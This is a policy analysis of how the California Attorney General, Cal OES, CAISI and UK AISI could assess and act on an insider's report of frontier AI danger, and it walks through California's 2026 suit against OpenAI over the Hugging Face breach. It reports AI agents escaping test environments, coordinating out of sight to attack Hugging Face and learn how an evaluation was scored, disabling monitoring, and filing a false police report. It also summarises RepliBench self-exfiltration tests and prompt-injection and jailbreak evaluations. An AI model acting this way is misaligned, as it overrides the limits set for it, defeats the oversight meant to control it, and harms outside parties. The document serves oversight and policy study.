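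The arrangement leaves California with no single obvious office for this expertise. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) criticizes SB 53 for having "no dedicated regulatory body" and dispersing its functions. The person in state government best qualified to assess an insider's report may therefore work in a different office from the one that receives it.

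Governor Newsom has mainly looked outside government for the missing skills. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that he ordered Cal OES and the Government Operations Agency to recommend new rules, including a requirement for external safety evaluators, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked outside websites. The agency wrote its recommendations with four outside advisers, one of them a former senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute.

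The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes a new system for certifying independent verification organizations with "sufficient technical expertise" to review models for safety risks. A companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Both could eventually give the Attorney General a list of vetted specialists to call. The Governor has also proposed mandatory independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. If the Legislature agrees, an investigator could compare an insider's logs with independent test results for the same model, which is much quicker than starting from nothing.

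### UK AISI

UK AISI is the best equipped of these offices to investigate the San Francisco researcher's claim. In 2025 it said it had more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing resources. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the developers that voluntarily give it access to unreleased models. It also wrote Inspect, free software that many other testers use to run evaluations.

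Its researchers have studied almost exactly what she fears. In April 2025 they published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether a model could copy itself and survive outside its developer's control. They divided the problem into four abilities:

- obtaining money and computing power;
- getting a model's weights out of wherever the developer keeps them;
- installing the copy on new computers;
- keeping it running there for a long time.

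The researchers wrote 86 tasks in 20 families to test whether five frontier models could replicate themselves. A model passed a task if at least one of ten attempts succeeded. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 families on the hardest versions. Models could rent cloud servers and extract weights that had only simple protection. They struggled to pass the identity checks that some sellers require and to set up a copy that would last. The researchers concluded that none of the five posed a credible threat of replicating itself, but that models were improving rapidly.

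Those scores are now far out of date, but the method is still useful. It would let the institute ask precise questions about the San Francisco researcher's nine runs: whether the model found the weights, whether it had anywhere to send them, and whether the copy would have run when it arrived. A lawyer starting from the same logs might take weeks to think of these questions.

RepliBench is also of limited use here because it measures whether a model can do these things when a tester tells it to, while her logs concern whether a model tries to do them unprompted. Ability and attempts don't always go together, so the institute would need to look at both to assess her report. Testing whether the model tries depends heavily on reproducing her exact setup.

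### CAISI

CAISI started with much less money than its British counterpart, and its present size is harder to establish. In 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It can also draw on other federal agencies, including the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories employ experts on nuclear and biological weapons. This makes it better at estimating harm than one would expect from its own budget.

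In September 2025, for example, it published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some of the tests measured how easily AI agents could be hijacked. Evaluators gave an agent an ordinary job, such as handling a user's email, and hid malicious instructions in the material it had to read. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on the American frontier models. In simulations, they sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

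The evaluators also tried a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests so that a model ignores its safety training. The same DeepSeek model then complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

DeepSeek publishes its weights, so CAISI could run the models on its own machines without asking anyone. An insider at an American company will usually be worried about a model whose weights are secret, which CAISI needs the company's help to test. With that help, CAISI can be very effective. OpenAI reported in 2025 that CAISI's staff found two previously unknown security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent product. They combined the flaws with a hijacking attack to take control of the computer the agent was using, and this succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

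A voluntary agreement works less well for a secret report, though, because the company decides which version of a model to hand over, and when. An insider may be worried about a version that only employees use, or one that behaved differently before its final round of training. CAISI's staff could test the version they have and find nothing wrong, without testing the one that worries her. UK AISI has the same problem.

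CAISI focuses on weapons and cybersecurity, so it is better suited to assess a report about a model that coaches people in making nerve agents than one about a model that hides its intentions. Its skills also depend on federal hiring. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that the government has to start rebuilding its expertise now.

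### Hiring experts for a case

Attorneys general who lack technical staff can hire outside experts, as they have long done when suing over subjects they did not understand at first. State lawyers who took on opioid manufacturers hired epidemiologists and economists. In the Microsoft antitrust case of the 1990s, which 20 states brought alongside the US Department of Justice, Microsoft said that Internet Explorer was an inseparable part of Windows. The government called Edward Felten, a computer scientist who had written a program to remove it. By this reasoning, an AI case needs good lawyers and a budget for witnesses, and the knowledge of any AI researchers an office employed would be out of date within a couple of years anyway.

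To pursue illegal gambling apps, California's Department of Justice asked in the 2026–27 budget for two deputy attorneys general, a legal secretary and money for outside consultants. It expected to run one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years, and to rely on software consultants and expert witnesses for technical expertise.

But lawyers usually hire experts after they have opened a case, and an insider's report arrives before that, when someone has to decide whether to open one. Any investigator can download a gambling app from an app store, but the researcher's logs may be the only sign of the danger outside the company. If the first person to read them sees nothing remarkable, no one will hire an expert to look again. The suit against OpenAI in the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) followed incidents that were already public,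 so it doesn't show whether the office could have spotted them in a confidential report.

A state attorney general can rely on another agency's technical expertise, as California's did in the Volkswagen case. University researchers measured the company's diesel cars on the road and found that they emitted far more than they did in official tests. The California Air Resources Board, which has its own vehicle laboratory, then investigated and kept pressing until the company admitted in 2015 that it had cheated. The technical question was largely settled by the time the Attorney General's lawyers became involved. California has no agency with an equivalent laboratory for frontier AI.

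The timing objection seems right, but it supports a smaller remedy than SB 69's 28 staff. One or two experienced evaluators could understand a claim and make a first judgment of the evidence without a computing cluster, particularly if the office also kept a few outside specialists on contract who had already passed conflict checks and signed confidentiality agreements. The department's request for SB 53 included consultants, so it may already be able to pay for this. The office could then postpone the more expensive steps until it had decided that a report was serious, when the usual method of hiring experts works well.

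Finding those specialists may be harder than in medicine, which has thousands of independent professors. *Trust but Verify* acknowledges that frontier AI companies hold much of the relevant expertise. One person who wrote or advised on the guide has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined OpenAI. An office will find few candidates who understand the newest models and have no tie to any company that makes them.

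### Judging the witness as well as the model

Technical bodies, by contrast, are less skilled at assessing testimony. Their staff are used to measuring things for themselves, which works very well when they have access to the model. But parts of an insider's report may concern what an executive said in a meeting or why a team cancelled a test, which no benchmark can settle.

Interviewing a witness is a skill of its own. Trained investigators ask open questions, separate what the researcher saw from what a colleague told her, and find out who else could confirm it. They also ask about motives without making too much of them. A researcher who has just lost an argument about promotion may have a grudge and still be right about the model. Engineers could wrongly dismiss her because she seems angry, or believe everything she says because her statistics are good.

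Assessing a report also takes skill in handling evidence. A log of a model's behavior is usually just text, and anyone could type a convincing fake. To show that it is real, an investigator might match its timestamps and run numbers against the company's own records, or find a second employee who kept a copy. Someone also has to preserve the original file and record who has handled it. An evaluator who converts the log to a more convenient format and saves over the original has done nothing wrong by research standards, but may have given the company's lawyers an argument for excluding it from court.

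If the memo about monitoring came from the company's lawyers, it may be legally privileged, and investigators who read it could face a challenge to their whole case. Prosecutors and attorneys general have a separate team screen such documents first. A testing institute has little reason to have such a procedure, so an evaluator there would probably read the memo without screening it.

California's Department of Justice is much stronger on all of this. It employs sworn officers who investigate crimes from fraud to narcotics, and its forensic bureau handles evidence for police agencies that have no laboratory. The officers might not understand the researcher's nine runs, but they would know to take a clean copy of the logs and a dated statement from her on the first day. If the company later deleted its records or retrained the model, the copy and the statement could be the best evidence left.

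## What each office can compel, and how California has used its powers

An office that believes an insider's report still has to get the rest of the evidence from the company and then get the company to change what it is doing. State attorneys general can compel both, though it usually takes them months, while CAISI and UK AISI mostly have to ask companies to cooperate.

### A state attorney general's tools

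An attorney general often starts with a letter. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, led a coalition of states that wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Forkast reports that they demanded records on unreleased models, safety policies and testing procedures. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* puts the coalition at 15 states. A letter like this usually has no legal force by itself, but the states warned Altman that failing to preserve documents could lead to sanctions. If a company deletes records after such a warning, a judge in a later case has a reason to punish it.

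Sending a letter also alerts the company that the office is looking into it. That did no harm here because the breach was already public, but an office acting on a secret report might prefer to skip the letter.

The next tool is an investigative subpoena, an order to hand over documents or testify before any lawsuit is filed. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced one against OpenAI on August 24 (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). In California, the Government Code gives this power to the heads of state departments, including the Attorney General, for matters within their jurisdiction. They don't need proof of wrongdoing. The US Supreme Court held in 1950 that an agency may investigate on suspicion, or to satisfy itself that nobody is breaking the law, and California's Supreme Court later adopted that rule. A company can object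 that a subpoena is too broad or asks for privileged documents. If it refuses to comply, the Attorney General has to ask a judge for an order, and the company is in contempt only if it disobeys that order.

Insiders can make a subpoena much more effective by telling investigators which records to ask for. Investigators who don't know what a company keeps will ask for "all documents concerning" a subject, and the company's lawyers will decide what that covers. The safety researcher in San Francisco could tell them the name of the database that holds her 200 trial runs, the dates of the runs and who wrote the memo about monitoring. The investigators could then ask for a whole category of test records that includes hers, which would make it harder for the company to guess who had talked.

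If the documents show a violation, the Attorney General can sue. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and any one of the three is enough. An unlawful practice breaks some other law. A fraudulent one is likely to deceive the public, even if nobody can prove they relied on it. "Unfair" is the vaguest term and can cover conduct that no other law forbids. The Attorney General can also sue over a public nuisance, meaning something that interferes with the health, comfort or property of a whole community or a considerable number of people, and ask a judge to order whoever caused it to fix it.

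Private plaintiffs can use the Unfair Competition Law too, but since 2004 they have had to show that they lost money or property. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over incidents in which AI agents acted outside human control. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for an injunction against all five companies. The companies may well dispute whether the nonprofits lost money or property. An attorney general sues on behalf of the public and doesn't have to show such a loss.

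Someone worried about an imminent release would most want an injunction, which is a judge's order to do something or to stop doing it. A judge can grant a preliminary injunction before trial. In May 2020 California's attorney general and three city attorneys sued Uber and Lyft, partly under the Unfair Competition Law, for treating their drivers as contractors. In August a San Francisco judge ordered the companies to stop. They appealed, and the order never took effect because it was still on hold in November, when voters approved a ballot measure that exempted them. Three months from lawsuit to order is quick for a court, but a developer could finish testing a model and release it in that time.

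Under SB 53, a large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, and only the Attorney General can sue to recover the penalty. The act doesn't provide for an injunction against a developer that breaks its transparency rules, but an attorney general could seek one by arguing that a breach of SB 53 is an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so it would take 400 violations to reach SB 53's maximum for a single violation. But judges have a lot of freedom to decide what counts as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a companion law on false advertising, for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted misleading brochures and other marketing materials individually,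 at $1,250 per violation. A company that made misleading safety claims to millions of customers might therefore owe far more than one that had a few dozen dangerous accidents.

### When a danger breaks no law

LawAI warns that the California Attorney General has no clear mandate without a violation. This is true of SB 53, which the San Francisco researcher's company has not broken, but the older laws give the office slightly more scope to act.

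The Attorney General could probably issue a subpoena based on her report. The office enforces SB 53, and her logs would give it a fair reason to check whether the company's published account of its tests is accurate. It might find that the account is less honest than she thought. If the account proved accurate, the office would have learned a great deal about the danger but would still need a legal ground to act on it.

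It could then argue that releasing the model would be an unfair practice. California courts disagree about what "unfair" means in cases brought on behalf of consumers. Some weigh the harm of a practice against its usefulness, while others also require a link to a policy that the Legislature has written into law. SB 53 might supply that link, since legislators passed it to reduce catastrophic risk. The company would answer that the Legislature considered the subject and chose to require transparency, and that a judge should not add a safety standard the Legislature left out. This argument seems stronger the more closely the company has followed the act.

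A public nuisance claim doesn't require that anyone broke a statute. Santa Clara County and other local governments in California brought one against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes decades earlier, when it was legal to sell. The case lasted almost twenty years and ended in 2019 with a $305 million settlement. Other courts have been more cautious. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it thought nuisance law was a poor fit for the sale of a legal product.

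In both of those cases the harm had already happened. A judge can also stop a threatened nuisance, but would normally want strong evidence that the harm is likely and imminent. The nine escape attempts the researcher documented all happened inside a sealed test environment, and her managers maintain that their monitoring would catch a real one. A judge probably wouldn't stop a release on that evidence, at least until someone showed that the monitoring doesn't work.

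The US Attorney General has more intrusive tools, including grand jury subpoenas and search warrants, but needs a suspected violation of federal law to use them. Federal computer crime law mainly punishes intentional break-ins, and prosecutors would struggle to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant its agents to break into Hugging Face.

### What CAISI and UK AISI can ask for

CAISI can ask a developer for early access to a model, test results or a conversation with its engineers, but the developer can refuse. CAISI's agreements with companies are voluntary, and it cannot fine a company that stops cooperating.

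Companies have reasons to cooperate with CAISI. They get free testing from people who can consult the government's weapons experts, and refusing it would look bad if something later went wrong. OpenAI quickly fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, but it had its own reasons to fix them. Insiders often go to the government because their managers already know about a problem and have decided to accept it, and a voluntary agreement gives CAISI little power to change that decision.

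In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law about industrial supply, to order developers of the largest models to report their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Biden's order suggests that a president could compel some disclosure again without a new act of Congress, though not necessarily through CAISI.

Neither of the federal measures of October 2026 lets CAISI demand a model, a document or a witness. The White House put an official at the Department of War, not CAISI, in charge of incident disclosure. A developer that ignored the instruction to disclose incidents might lose goodwill or government contracts, but it would not owe a statutory penalty, because a White House task force cannot create one by itself. The federal agencies' guide to incident response is voluntary.

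UK AISI's access to models rests on similar goodwill. Leading developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 that governments should test their models before release. Five months later, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not yet given the institute a model to test in advance. Access has improved a great deal since then, but the institute has no legal power to insist on it. The British government promised in July 2024 to put binding requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. A promise of legislation gives the institute no more authority over a company that declines a test. (The EU AI Office, by contrast, can demand information from developers by law.)

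If either institute received the researcher's report, it could ask her company for the newest model and include a self-copying test among its usual ones. A refusal would be informative, and the institute could report it to ministers or, in CAISI's case, the Secretary of Commerce. The institute could also call the company's security team the same afternoon, which is faster than anything an attorney general can do in court. That might be enough if the company had missed the problem.

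### What Cal OES can require

SB 53 requires developers to send Cal OES incident reports and risk summaries, but Cal OES can do very little about their contents. The act does not let it subpoena the logs behind a report, inspect a company's systems or order a pause. If a report is late or obviously incomplete, Cal OES can tell the Attorney General, who alone can seek a penalty.

Cal OES can pass reports to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. It can also adopt regulations that let a developer meet a comparable federal reporting standard instead of California's. Only the Legislature can change the definition of a critical safety incident.

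| Office | Documents the company wants to keep | Testing an unreleased model | Making the company change | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | Subpoena, which a court can enforce | Possible in a lawsuit if a judge allows it | Injunction from a court | Up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, or $2,500 under the Unfair Competition Law |
| Cal OES | Only the reports and summaries that SB 53 requires | No power | No power | None of its own |
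| CAISI | On request | With the company's consent | Advice | None |
| UK AISI | On request | With the company's consent | Advice | None |

### The Hugging Face breach

California's suit against OpenAI shows how these powers work on a frontier developer. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models ran as agents, carrying out long tasks with little human direction. Agents got out of the environment and broke into Hugging Face in an attack that lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

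The independent evaluator METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face concluded the agents were after the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR thought their main motive was to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

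The direct damage was modest. Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets and affected no other models, datasets or applications that its customers use. In its own report, published on August 26, OpenAI acknowledged that the models had also compromised parts of its research infrastructure, but said the incident had not affected its customers' data or its products.

Other incidents came to light over the following months. The nonprofits in the Irreplaceable Education Fund suit list an attempt to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico, unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic's models were responsible for some of these, including the false police report, and OpenAI's for others.

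### Why OpenAI did not have to report it

California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, and on most readings they were right, because nobody was hurt. A critical safety incident requires harm unless a model deceived its own developer, which is harder to rule out.

OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the act's exception for tests designed to provoke deception may not apply. But escaping through a weak barrier is not necessarily deception. Even if some agents did deceive OpenAI, the act lets the company make the initial judgment about whether their behavior showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company has an obvious interest in deciding that the risk was lower.

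A later episode may fit the definition better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If an agent did this by deceiving OpenAI during ordinary work, the remaining question would again be how much it raised catastrophic risk.

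Governor Newsom has proposed expanding incident reporting. The simplest way would be to require companies to report any serious loss of control, whether or not it hurts anyone. The federal agencies' voluntary standard already covers such "control incidents". Near misses are useful because they are much more common than disasters, and a state that hears only about injuries will learn very late that a model is getting better at escaping.

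The main practical objection to a wider reporting threshold is volume. According to the nonprofits' complaint, news organizations reported that AI companies were investigating first dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar events. The two staff proposed for SB 53 work at Cal OES could not read thousands of reports carefully, and they might miss serious events among minor ones, such as an agent ignoring a paywall. A wider threshold would probably require more staff or a rule letting companies report minor events in batches.

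Changing the threshold would also expose companies that failed to report to larger penalties. If SB 53 had required a report for each loss of control, a large developer that failed to file 80 of them could have faced up to $80 million in penalties.

### The investigation

In September, Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico, quotes him as saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start".

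California's attorney general already had an unusual connection to OpenAI, because the office supervises charities and a nonprofit controls OpenAI's business. Bonta allowed the company's 2025 restructuring under a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. An attorney general has no such agreement to enforce against a developer that was never a charity.

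The California Attorney General's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on September 30. The office said it was also monitoring whether the rest of the industry complies with California law (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. He accuses the company of refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

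Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, reports that OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on September 25 and that the pause ended on October 1. Training therefore resumed the day after Bonta served the subpoena. A subpoena does not give an attorney general the power to prevent a company from resuming training.

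### The suit

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the nonprofit and the company it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 47 days after the subpoena. He brought the case under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The complaint's caption does not cite SB 53.

On safety, Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable. According to the complaint, OpenAI knew that its models could carry out cyberattacks and often behaved deceptively or destructively to complete a task. Bonta alleges that the company builds safeguards into the models it sells but deliberately omits or removes them in some experiments, and that it ran these experiments in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources.

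Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public. The company had given assurances that it tested models in secure, constantly monitored environments, and Bonta alleges that it failed to follow its own policies. Headwaters Wire identifies one of those policies as the continuous monitoring described in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published safety policy. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so the same facts might support a claim under that act, which carries much larger penalties. Bonta may have preferred the older law because it allows an injunction and the recovery of profits, or because he was unsure whether SB 53 covered this document and these dates.

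According to the complaint, Xinhua reports, OpenAI acknowledged to Bonta's investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had made only 27 such incidents public.

The figure doesn't show how dangerous the other incidents were. Some may have been as minor as an agent opening a website it was not supposed to visit. Bonta told reporters that the incidents involved "loss of control and access to third-party networks and websites", but he also said OpenAI had not given his office the details it needed to evaluate them. Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026) includes both remarks, taken from a CNBC report.

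Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices he considers illegal and to abate the nuisance. He also asks for restitution to anyone who lost money because of those practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the judge counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. They could be much higher if the judge counted misleading statements to customers separately. In either case, the order to change its testing practices would probably cost OpenAI more than the penalties.

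OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address its models' behavior since July. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the company pointed to its technical report, an independent report it had commissioned and published, its notices to affected organizations and its stronger safeguards. OpenAI complained that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found, and said it would keep working constructively with Bonta's office.

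The complaint about being singled out is partly fair, since Anthropic's agents also caused incidents and the nonprofits sued five companies. But OpenAI's agents carried out the largest known attack. The complaint is also no answer to the accusation that OpenAI misled people about its own monitoring, and no explanation for why it had disclosed 27 incidents and not 80.

In court, OpenAI's lawyers could make better arguments than this, such as that an internal experiment is not a business practice, that the company never promised its test environments were perfect, or that a break-in at one platform does not interfere with the rights of a whole community. The nuisance claim looks riskier than the claim about misleading statements, because California courts have mostly applied nuisance law to physical conditions such as pollution and lead paint. The claim about misleading statements is closer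 to the usual work of the office's consumer lawyers.

No ruling had emerged by late November. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) reported on November 23 that Bonta had defended the suit in his weekly newsletter, writing that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety". A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so the judge may not consider the legal arguments until well into 2027.

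### Where the evidence came from

Much of the technical evidence came from OpenAI and METR. The complaint's figures for the number of agents involved match METR's August findings. OpenAI's August report had described how the agents escaped and compromised its systems. Boone notes that Bonta also relies on OpenAI's October finding about disabled monitoring, and on a November research report in which the company found that more capable models are harder to supervise.

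The office could therefore sue without testing a model. It had plenty of lawyers who could do the necessary work of comparing what OpenAI's researchers had published with what the company had promised the public. The case is good evidence that an attorney general with few AI specialists can act on a technical failure once experts have explained it in public. But much of the case against OpenAI came from its candor about its models, and other companies may publish less as a result.

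The investigation revealed a count of more than 80 incidents, which the published reports had not included. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI could have required OpenAI to provide that number. But Bonta's subpoena, which no court had yet enforced, was not enough to get the details behind it. The lawsuit gives him more ways to seek them, including questioning OpenAI's engineers under oath and requesting to inspect its systems, with a judge to settle disputes.

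There is no public sign that an insider's disclosure started or shaped the case. The complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", but their warning was about the general pace of AI progress, not Hugging Face. A confidential source could still have helped, since a careful office would keep an insider out of a public filing. Bonta makes his allegations "on information and belief", a standard legal phrase that does not reveal his sources. He alleges that OpenAI's culture put growth ahead of safety, which an employee might have told him, though he could also have inferred it from the company's conduct.

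### A warning in June

The suit is weaker evidence of how the office would have handled a warning before the attack. By the time Bonta began his formal investigation, Hugging Face had discovered the break-in, OpenAI had confirmed it, and METR had analyzed it, so he did not have to decide whether to believe a single employee's account.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer protected by SB 53 had noticed in June 2026 that agents were leaving the test environment and taken the logs to Bonta's office. The office could have sent OpenAI a letter within days or a subpoena within a few weeks. But the real subpoena produced little in 47 days, and the warning signs that Bonta describes appeared only weeks before the attack. Unless OpenAI had tightened its controls in response to the first letter, the agents would probably have reached Hugging Face before the matter got to court.

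A phone call from CAISI might have worked better in those weeks if OpenAI's security staff had not yet understood the logs. If they had understood them and continued testing, the call would have changed little, and only the Attorney General's slower powers would have been binding on OpenAI.

The Attorney General's first annual report on covered employees' disclosures is due in January 2027. It may show whether anyone at a frontier developer made a disclosure to the office in the act's first year, but because it will be an anonymized summary, it is unlikely to show whether the office acted in time.

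## Handling classified and hazardous information

Few strangers could do much harm with the San Francisco researcher's logs of escape attempts, so a leak would mostly hurt her and her company. A log in which a model coaches someone through growing a dangerous pathogen could do more harm if leaked, so the office that receives it has to keep it from hackers and from most of its own staff. If a government agency took part in the test, the insider may commit a crime by sending the log to an office that isn't cleared to hold it.

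### Four kinds of sensitive content

Classified information is government information that an official has decided needs protection at the Confidential, Secret or Top Secret level. The White House's *Executive Order 13549* (2010) defines it to include only information that the US government owns, controls or produces, or that someone produces for it. A company's own test results are therefore not classified, however alarming, but they can become classified if the company ran the test with or for an agency.

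Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, nearly all information about designing nuclear weapons and producing the material for them belongs to a separate legal category called Restricted Data, unless the government has released it. No official has to mark it first, so lawyers call it "born secret". In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb whose author said he had used only unclassified sources. A judge blocked the article, but the government dropped the case when similar material appeared elsewhere. No higher court decided whether the rule can bind private citizens who work out such information for themselves.

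The same problem could arise with AI. If a model worked out a detail of nuclear weapon design during a company's private test, the log might contain Restricted Data even though nobody involved had a clearance. An employee reading the log would have no good way to tell whether it did. Her safest first call would be to the Department of Energy, which administers Restricted Data, and she should say only that a model has produced something about nuclear weapons.

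US law has no general rule about who may receive hazardous information, meaning unclassified material that could help someone do serious harm. An employee can usually show biological test results to an American official without breaking a secrecy law. Export controls are the main complication, because emailing technical details about certain pathogens to someone abroad can count as an export that needs a license.

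Almost any useful disclosure about an unreleased model will contain trade secrets, which are information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives an employee immunity from trade secret claims if she discloses them in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law may not have this immunity. If she is a covered employee under SB 53, that law still overrides any confidentiality agreement that would stop her from reporting, and she could argue that a trade secrets suit was retaliation. The federal immunity doesn't mention foreign officials, so it probably wouldn't cover a report to UK AISI.

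| Content | Who may lawfully receive it | What an insider risks by choosing the wrong office |
|---|---|---|
| Classified information | People with a clearance and a need to know | Prosecution and the loss of her own clearance |
| Restricted Data | People authorized under the Atomic Energy Act | Prosecution, with penalties that depend heavily on intent |
| Hazardous information | Usually any US official, though sending it abroad may need a license | Her job, and harm to the public if it leaks |
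| Trade secrets | US officials and lawyers, in confidence, to report suspected lawbreaking | Her job and a lawsuit |

One log can fall into several rows. A biological test log, for example, is usually both hazardous and a trade secret, so an insider who has dealt with one problem may still have the other.

### Clearance and need to know

A security clearance is the government's decision that it can trust someone with secrets up to a certain level. Investigators check things like the person's finances, criminal record and foreign contacts. *Access to Classified Information*, a 1995 executive order, created a uniform federal program for these decisions. To read a particular document, a person with a clearance must also need it for an official task, a condition known as need to know.

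A California narcotics agent who got a Top Secret clearance through a federal task force still shouldn't see a classified AI evaluation, because the agent's job doesn't require it. In principle, whoever lawfully holds classified information judges whether the next reader needs it, but an insider would be unwise to rely on her own judgment if the agency that owns the information hasn't agreed.

Classified files also have to stay in approved rooms and on approved computer systems. If someone emails one to an ordinary office, technicians have to isolate and clean every machine it reached. An insider who emailed one to an attorney general's office could face prosecution and put the investigators' computers out of use.

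### Clearances for state officials

State officials get clearances through a program that Executive Order 13549 created and the Department of Homeland Security runs. A federal agency must sponsor the official and decide whether they are eligible. The clearance is normally limited to Secret, and the agency can grant a higher one only if it finds that the official has a "demonstrated and foreseeable need". Once one agency grants a clearance, the others must accept it.

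Governors can see classified information without a background investigation if they sign a nondisclosure agreement and nothing disqualifies them, but they can't delegate this privilege. Governor Newsom could therefore read a classified report about a model but not show it to the Cal OES staff with the expertise to understand it. State attorneys general don't get this exception.

The state personnel covered by the order also include elected officials, law enforcement personnel and the staff of emergency management agencies, so Bonta, his sworn agents and the AI staff at Cal OES could all seek sponsorship. The civil lawyers and technologists most likely to read an AI disclosure at the Attorney General's office are less clearly covered, though some might count as "appointed officials".

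A state building can hold documents classified up to Secret once federal inspectors accredit it. Anything classified higher must stay at a site that a federal agency runs full time. California already has secure rooms at its fusion centers, where state, local and federal officers share intelligence about terrorism and crime. The Attorney General's staff could probably use one of these rooms.

California's Department of Justice doesn't appear to have said whether the people who would read AI disclosures hold security clearances. The nearest comparison is with election officials. The National Association of Secretaries of State (NASS, 2026) told the White House in March that most states' chief election officials and their essential staff hold Secret clearances, and that many hold Top Secret ones. Election officials have a dedicated federal clearance program, which states' AI staff seem to lack,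 but NASS complained that processing of new applications was on hold, leaving newly elected officials without access.

In the National Archives' *NARA-SLTPS Public Meeting Transcript* (2024), the chair of a committee on state and local clearances recalled members' frustration that clearance processing didn't work the way Homeland Security said it did. A participant replied that the department had since sped up. Even if it has, a state office that applied only after receiving an insider's classified report would probably be too late to help with an imminent release.

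The federal government can also withdraw a state official's access to classified information. Pitt to the Point's *Trump Revokes Security Clearance For Biden, Top Democratic Officials* reports that President Trump announced he had revoked the clearances of eight Democrats, including New York's attorney general, Letitia James. If a state were investigating a project that the federal government wanted to protect, the federal government would decide which state officials could read the classified evidence.

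The US Attorney General has none of these difficulties, because the Department of Justice has its own national security lawyers, secure rooms and, in the FBI, thousands of investigators with security clearances.

### SB 53's rules on confidentiality

Most reports to California will be unclassified, and the state relies on SB 53 to protect them. The act exempts companies' incident reports, their summaries of internal risk, and covered employees' disclosures from public records requests. The California Legislature's stated reason was that releasing such documents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

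The exemption lets an office refuse a records request, but it doesn't prohibit the office from releasing a report on its own initiative. It also applies only to reports that covered employees make under the act. To withhold a payroll clerk's report of lawbreaking, the office would need another exemption, such as an older one for complaints to the Attorney General and investigation files.

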